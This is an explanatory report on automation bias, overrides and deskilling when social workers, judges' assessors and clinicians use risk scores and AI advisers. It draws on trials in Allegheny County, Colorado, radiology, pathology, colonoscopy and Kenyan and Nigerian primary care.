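Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial of its screening tool, mainly for practical reasons (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a similar tool in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681 (*Better Together?*, 2026). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care.

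The score used only past child welfare records that the teams could already read. Nobody had to consult it, and no score triggered an investigation. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams with the tool investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

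The score helped without leading teams to investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills argue that it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could consider what the new allegation meant in light of that history. They analysed the notes teams wrote during discussions and found that teams with the tool appeared to pay more attention to matters the score did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The gains were greatest in complex cases, including those in which workers had expressed uncertainty.

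Teams may also have considered how much a visit would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. Suppose a team can visit only one of two families. The first has a 40% risk of serious harm, which a visit would reduce to 38% because a social worker already goes there every week. The second has a 15% risk, which a visit would reduce to 5%. The score ranks the first family higher, but visiting the second prevents five times as much harm. A team that overrules the score to visit the second family makes the better decision, although a test based on risk alone would probably count it as an error.

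This explanation is less certain than the fall in admissions. The notes record what teams discussed, but not necessarily why they decided as they did. The trial also had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how that would have worked. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than either the score alone or a rule requiring them to investigate high scores would have done. Racial and social gaps in harm roughly halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. The study is part of a research programme led by two of the tool's designers, although the hospital records come from outside the child protection agency.

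### When overriding lowers accuracy

Overrides have a worse record in criminal justice. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools that estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Among offenders whose risk level an assessor had changed, the area under the curve, the measure VioGén's developers also used, fell from 0.674 to 0.593 after the change. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the assessors' changes removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance.

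Part of that loss may not be real, because a raised risk level looks like an error if closer supervision then prevents a new offence. But the review found no general benefit from overrides, and it measured them against the outcome that the assessors were meant to predict. The case for overriding is stronger on a hotline, where staff must also decide whether a visit would help.

Some workers override the score because they refuse to use the tool. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three tools used in the United States and Britain. Nine combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with some doing more than one of these. One of those who ignored it said a low score would never make her reverse a decision to investigate. Others misunderstood the tool or expected it to be perfect.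 Some rejected it because they wrongly thought it couldn't take account of case notes.

Practitioners who combined the tool's advice with their own judgement could still judge badly. Snow asked practitioners about a child whom the tool rated as low risk, after telling them that a nearly identical child had been wrongly dismissed the week before. Several said they would be more cautious because of the earlier case. Seven of the nine who combined advice and judgement showed some bias of this kind.

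Deference may be more common than these interviews suggest. At two of the four sites, practitioners were not yet using the tool in their daily work and could only say what they expected to do. The one person who deferred had first said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow asked her to consider a child who had five flags, but whom she knew and had no concerns about, she said she would investigate immediately. She may have been cautious rather than deferential, but her first answer did not match what she later said she would do.

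Overriding a score can raise or lower accuracy. It helped in Allegheny when the software had left out history that workers could find in the records, but it lowered accuracy in criminal justice, where assessors were trying to predict the same outcome as the tool. The Colorado trial shows that access to a score can improve results even when staff don't follow it, but it did not test whether each override was right.

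### Why these workers did not defer

The most plausible explanation is that workers overrule the score because they have information it lacks. An Allegheny screener speaks to the caller and can read the full records, while the score summarises only the family's past. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was important, and the notes from Colorado also suggest that it was. The county's review also cites Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who found that staff at another Colorado agency relied less on the score when they had better information from elsewhere. None of these studies withheld the extra information from some workers to test whether they would defer to the score.

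Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool existed, with 16 junior full-time screeners, who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. Juniors followed the tool slightly more closely. As the score rose from 1 to 20, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors, other things being equal. The study found no evidence that seniors were better at compensating for wrong scores. It did not measure the quality of decisions, so following the tool more closely could be good or bad. Supervisors may also have given seniors harder cases in ways that the data do not show.

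The Colorado trial cannot separate the effect of voluntary use from the effect of the score itself, because everyone in the treatment group could choose whether to consult the score. Allegheny's mandatory label led to more investigations, but staff often rejected it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they closed 34% of the cases with the label, while Cheng and colleagues, using a different sample, put the share at 21% of children. Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues, in interviews described in the county's review, that they felt pushed to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

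None of these studies compared offices that had a target for following the tool with offices that had none. They also didn't vary the time workers had, although an Allegheny screener spends about half an hour on a call and its report, while the average Polish profiling interview lasted about five minutes. The order of the steps may matter too. Cheng and colleagues say screeners made their recommendation before they ran the tool, which would have given them a view of their own to defend, but Cheng and Chouldechova describe the recommendation as coming afterwards.

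Another possibility is that accepting a high score in Allegheny creates work. The agency investigates as many families as its resources allow, so staff may close some high-scoring cases for lack of investigators. In Poland, accepting the profile saved the counsellor time. A shortage of staff could therefore raise the override rate in Allegheny and lower it in Poland, even if workers in both places trusted their tools equally.

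### The tool in 2026

The tool appears to be still in use. Allegheny County's undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense in late October 2026. But the tool now presents its advice differently than it did in the period most of these studies cover. The second version dropped the prediction of repeat reports, and by April 2024 the software was selecting a default decision for some cases. It defaults to an investigation if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and to closing the report if the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven. In both situations the screener sees a label instead of a number.

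The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says supervisors can override either default and regularly do, but no recent override rate appears to be public. During the software fault, staff were best at catching cases whose scores were too low, and they could do so without overriding a default. Now a screener who wants a family labelled low risk to be investigated needs a supervisor to override the low-risk default.

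## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong advice

A software fault gave Allegheny's hotline staff wrong scores. In experiments with doctors, researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong and count how often the doctors follow it. The researchers know the right diagnosis and what evidence each doctor had, so they can measure over-reliance in the strict sense. Some experiments use image-recognition programs that mark or classify scans, and others use language models.

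### Why researchers plant errors

A real tool tends to fail on difficult cases, which doctors may also get wrong without it. When the tool and the doctor are both wrong, it is hard to tell whether the advice misled the doctor. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately giving wrong advice on cases comparable to the rest. In the full design, doctors judge some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none.

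Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points. A researcher who left out the cases without advice would see only the 45-point gap between correct and wrong advice, and couldn't tell that 15 of those points came from the benefit of correct advice.

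If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, the doctors' accuracy is 90*p* + 45(1 − *p*), which is above 75% when *p* is more than two thirds. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, they would get almost 88% of cases right. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, they would get 67.5% right. Such an experiment measures how doctors react to wrong advice, but not whether they would be better off without the tool.

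*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that compared correct and incorrect advice with a baseline. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, presumably measured in odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. With incorrect advice, accuracy fell significantly below the baseline.

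A doctor who gives a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice may have made a different mistake instead of following the advice. For this reason, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts automation bias only when the resident's answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion.

### Mammograms, brain scans and experience

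In a peer-reviewed 2023 experiment that later studies often cite, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 12 of the suggestions were wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms.

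The radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. The table gives their accuracy when it was wrong, as reported in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. It also gives results from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without an AI tool. These results are for scans on which the tool had flagged something harmless.

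| Reader's experience | Mammograms: correct after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, experienced readers resisted wrong advice better. The most experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed by the false alarms, but the most experienced readers of mammograms still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This may be partly because the brain-scan advice was easier to check, since it marked a place on the scan, while the mammography advice gave only a category for the whole mammogram. Each percentage in the brain-scan study also comes from only 30 readings, apparently three readers with ten scans each, so one unusual reader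 could change a group's result.

Every case in the mammography experiment came with advice, so the fall in accuracy from 80% combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which would be a poor record for a real screening tool.

### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

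Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. The other half received six recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify. A doctor who followed an erroneous recommendation had therefore relied too much on the advice, even by the strict definition.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with erroneous advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

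These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If those cases did not contribute to the gap, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors must have been larger.

The trial had no group without advice, so the 14 points again combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Sánchez reports that in an earlier randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If right advice helped the Pakistani doctors as little, nearly all of the 14 points would be harm. But the researchers had made sure that the control group's advice was right, so it should have helped more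 than GPT-4's ordinary answers.

The trial first appeared as a preprint, but Sánchez, who accepted only peer-reviewed work as primary data, includes it among nine key studies. The doctors worked on fictitious patients and may be more careful with real ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no sign that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their notes.

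### Mistakes the tools made themselves

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a tool makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) used the tool's own errors and recorded each doctor's answer before and after the advice. The 46 doctors, who all worked in dermatology, answered 16 questions each and then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and has a language model write a reply with citations.

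Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the doctor switched to a wrong answer. The other six changes from right to wrong must have happened when CORA was right, so wrong advice did not cause all of them.

The doctors also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. They abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. Citations are supposed to help doctors check advice, but here they may have made wrong answers more convincing. They may not have caused all of the difference, because doctors who were already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously.

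The number of patients affected depends on how often the tool is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a preprint, reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read slides with and without an image-recognition tool. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of these, pathologists adopted the tool's error and made a worse diagnosis. That is 10% of the wrong predictions but only 0.2% of all aided readings.

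The benefits of a good tool can far outweigh such losses. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which can be tumours that screening missed, were no more common in the AI group. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

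### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a time limit makes doctors more dependent on advice. The peer-reviewed article extends their 2025 analysis. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an image-recognition model. Both times, half of the images had a time limit. The researchers planted no errors, since the model was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

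An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without help gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert was already wrong. If the model had been wrong in a quarter of the cases, for example, 7% of all estimates would be 28% of the estimates made with wrong advice. But some experts may have switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one by chance, since experts' estimates of the same image vary when made two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

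Few experts need to adopt the model's number outright for errors to occur. Rosbach and colleagues describe the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

If an expert's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and *w* is 0.5, the final estimate is 30%, halfway between the two and above the 25% threshold. The laboratory may then run the DNA test on a sample with too few tumour cells, which can give a falsely negative result and lead to the wrong treatment. With a *w* of 0.2, the final estimate would be 24%, below the threshold, and the error would do no harm. In the experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

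The time limit did not make harmful reversals more frequent, but the experts' answers in those cases were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. These results partly agree with the prescribing experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, in which harder tasks and interruptions did not worsen automation bias. The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Offloading Score* (2026), Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 40 software developers either one hour or four to complete a task with AI tools. They estimated that the tools saved developers 45% of the steps in the one-hour session and 31% in the four-hour session.

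More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in a decision made with the tool may therefore reflect its advice as much as her own judgement.

### Skill loss in Polish colonoscopy clinics

Endoscopists move a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced such a tool, which switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In the peer-reviewed study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced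 with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Experience did not prevent the fall, since these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), so the fall was apparently confined to less dangerous growths.

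In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and included more men, which raises it. These differences do not explain the fall in detection, because adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio from 0.73 to 0.69, a slightly larger drop.

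Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. The true increase was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. Hurried endoscopists might find fewer adenomas even if their skills had not declined. A comparison with similar clinics that had not yet introduced AI could have separated the effect of workload from a loss of skill.

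If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have grown used to waiting for the marks and searched less carefully on days without them, rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov make a similar point in a published reply, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

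van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who no longer need to watch every frame may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Nobody measured in the Polish clinics whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else.

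In their answer to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori call the work hypothesis-generating. They add that a loss of unaided skill could distort the results of randomised trials, in which the same doctors often examine patients both with and without AI. A combined analysis of 20 such trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If working with AI had lowered the doctors' unaided detection by six points, as it may have done in Poland, AI would have improved on their original performance by only about two. It is not known whether this distortion exists or how large it is.

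Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026, but the review's evidence on skill loss still comes only from the Polish study. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### Remedies and what they cost

Trials with doctors offer only weak support for Ujué Agudo's proposal that users record their own decision before they see the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors saw a language model's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. The doctors in the CORA study gave their own answers first but still abandoned 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

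Recording a doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice makes deference visible. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a classification, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI having pointed out something they had missed and trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Deciding first requires a full unaided reading of every case, so a hospital that bought the tool to save time would lose much of that time again.

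Extra time can also help after the advice arrives. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of decisions under time pressure, in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough time to consider it and relied on it more when they had little time to look at the case beforehand. An extra two minutes per case would add 80 minutes to a day of 40 cases. *AI Consilium* also reports that doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it but took longer.

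Explanations and general warnings do little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even when researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and images showing the basis of the advice did not remove the effect.

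Warnings about a particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour showing how three other language models rated the recommendation's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

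The gain could be anywhere from slight to substantial, and the trial did not test the two parts of the warning separately. Using planted errors may also make this remedy look more effective than it is. Three other models can easily give answers that differ from an error a researcher has written, but if ChatGPT makes an error of its own and the other models all make it too, the light will be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A doctor can read the colour in seconds, but a red light helps only if the doctor has time to look at the case again.

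A tool can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more missed cases (false negatives). Doctors have nothing extra to read, but they have to handle the hardest cases without help.

In the Pakistani trial, planted errors still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, as training partly did in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The training took as long as diagnosing 96 cases at 12.5 minutes each.

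To preserve unaided skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. Practice on real patients could miss disease that the AI would have helped to find. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, endoscopists found adenomas in roughly 9 to 14 more patients out of every 100 when they used AI. Clinics with a similar gain would miss adenomas in about that many more patients for every 100 they examined without AI. Practice on recordings or simulators would avoid this but would take up working time.

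Hospitals could also plant errors in routine work and show doctors which ones they had followed. The trials described here used planted errors to measure reliance but did not test whether such feedback reduces it. This would take little time. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day at four minutes each, and the hospital adds one old scan with wrong AI advice for every 100 new ones. After 80 working days, she would have spent 160 minutes on 40 test scans. If she had followed the wrong advice on 20 of them, the hospital could estimate her rate of over-reliance at 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points.

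## Kenya: an AI adviser in primary care clinics

Clinical officers provide much of the primary care in Kenya. After three years of study and a one-year supervised internship, they diagnose and prescribe, often with no senior doctor to consult. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich countries. In experiments that planted errors in the advice given to doctors, the doctors could have found the errors with the knowledge and references they had. A clinical officer working alone may not be able to find them, but she also has more to gain from good advice.

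Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, according to Michigan Public (2026). She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits an AI tool that double-checks her work, and says she would have missed the defect "on any other day". Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, runs the tool, called AI Consult, on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o.

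### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. The second version has run automatically since January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works during a visit. The clinician types her notes into an electronic record. Each time she finishes a key field, such as the patient's complaint, the examination, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model everything she has entered so far, along with instructions, a summary of clinical guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

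| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing, though she can open the advice |
| Red pop-up | A critical safety concern | Open and acknowledge it before she continues |

The clinician makes every decision herself. After acknowledging a red warning, she can change her plan or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the record again.

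Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained her plan and found it awkward to take back. The model's advice is also based only on what she has typed. If she doesn't notice that a baby is struggling to breathe, it won't be in the record, and the model may return a green tick.

### Fewer errors in the records

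Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. These add up to 39,579, although Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849. The software also ran during the second group's visits but hid its warnings from the clinicians, so the researchers could see which warnings they would have received.

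A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study was about an AI tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Every column of the table except the last covers the main period, from March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

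| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which is a large benefit if the physicians' ratings are sound. By the same ratings, nearly half of the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that the unusually high starting error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions in errors. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

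Random disagreement between raters would tend to hide a benefit rather than create the appearance of one. A greater concern is that the tool led clinicians to write more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490 without it. A physician who reads a fuller note may rate the same care more highly.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

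OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped analyze and report the results. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, so a clinic may get different results today.

### Unresolved red warnings

Penda's managers track the share of visits that end with a red warning unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Clinicians in that group were either missing or disregarding them.

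In March the managers began to actively support the tool. They appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. They also told each clinician her rate of unresolved warnings and how it ranked among her colleagues'. By the end of the study the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and was still 40% among the rest.

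The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were also larger after the first month. But Penda had used that month to fix slow responses and adjust the warnings, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the managers' efforts. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, and the reduction in testing errors was no larger after the first month.

A low rate of unresolved warnings is desirable only if the warnings are right, and the physicians' ratings give some idea of how often they were. Diagnostic errors were present in 46% of visits where the final signal for the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment errors, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For tests, the colour made no clear difference. The signals are therefore useful for diagnosis and treatment, but a clinician who takes a green tick as approval of her treatment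 will miss an error in about a third of the visits where she sees one. Nobody measured whether the tick made clinicians less careful.

Some red warnings were unhelpful. One clinician complained that she got them for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. If her managers rank her by unresolved warnings, she has a reason to clear this one by changing a sensible prescription or rewording the record until the warning turns yellow. By the end of the study, at least one in ten clinicians with the tool had no unresolved red warnings, which could reflect excellent care or deference to the tool.

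Clinicians in the AI group also came to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first signal for some part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, the opposite of the skill loss that may have occurred in Polish colonoscopy clinics. This is encouraging, especially since the fall also appeared in treatment decisions. But the clinicians still had the tool, and some of what they learned may have been how to write notes that avoid warnings. Penda could find out more by returning some clinicians to the silent version and having physicians examine the same patients.

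### Harm from wrong advice

The 2025 study could not measure how often clinicians followed wrong advice. The physicians rated the care in the final record, so they could not tell whether the model had suggested a wrong drug or the clinician had thought of it herself. The fall in errors is a net figure, so some new errors could have occurred alongside a larger number of prevented ones.

Penda also examined 12 safety reports from its staff and found none in which the advice had caused harm. No such cases in 20,589 visits would normally imply, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 6,900. But this holds only if staff reported every case, and they cannot report harm that nobody has noticed or connected with the advice.

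The reports include one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the model produced several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In another case, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the model did not suggest a safer one.

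Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined the advice that the earlier version gave in 1,469 consultations from 2024. Physicians judged that 115 of the model's answers (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, a combined 58%, but across the whole sample they changed their notes in only 38% of consultations.

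The two percentages are not quite comparable, so they do not establish that clinicians preferred the harmful advice. In 37 cases, the harm was that the model had failed to mention an important diagnosis. If the clinician had missed it too, the final record would contain the error even though she had changed nothing. The advice reduced a risk in 118 consultations, and follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

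### The randomised trial of 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a larger test of whether patients benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

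The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

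These figures suggest AI Consult might prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that measuring a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool did not appear to cause any serious events, but the researchers warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

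The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. Penda had offered the first version at all its clinics in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. If those lessons lasted, they would narrow the difference between the groups.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Their acceptance rate was about 20%, or 77% counting partial acceptance.

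The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 warnings were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice, which the officer had presumably ignored or followed only in part. In this trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance.

### A less favourable result from Nigeria

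The Kenyan panel judged the advice from records, whereas the physicians in a working paper by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had seen the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers drafted care plans for 660 patients and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers limited these blinded comparisons to 491 patients because a software error had fixed the order of the plans for the others.

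The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised versions, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers dropped some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

The ratings in both Kenyan studies came from records, which may exaggerate how much a tool improves care. If a health worker fails to ask about a symptom, neither the model nor an academic physician reading her notes can take it into account, but a physician in the next room can ask the patient.

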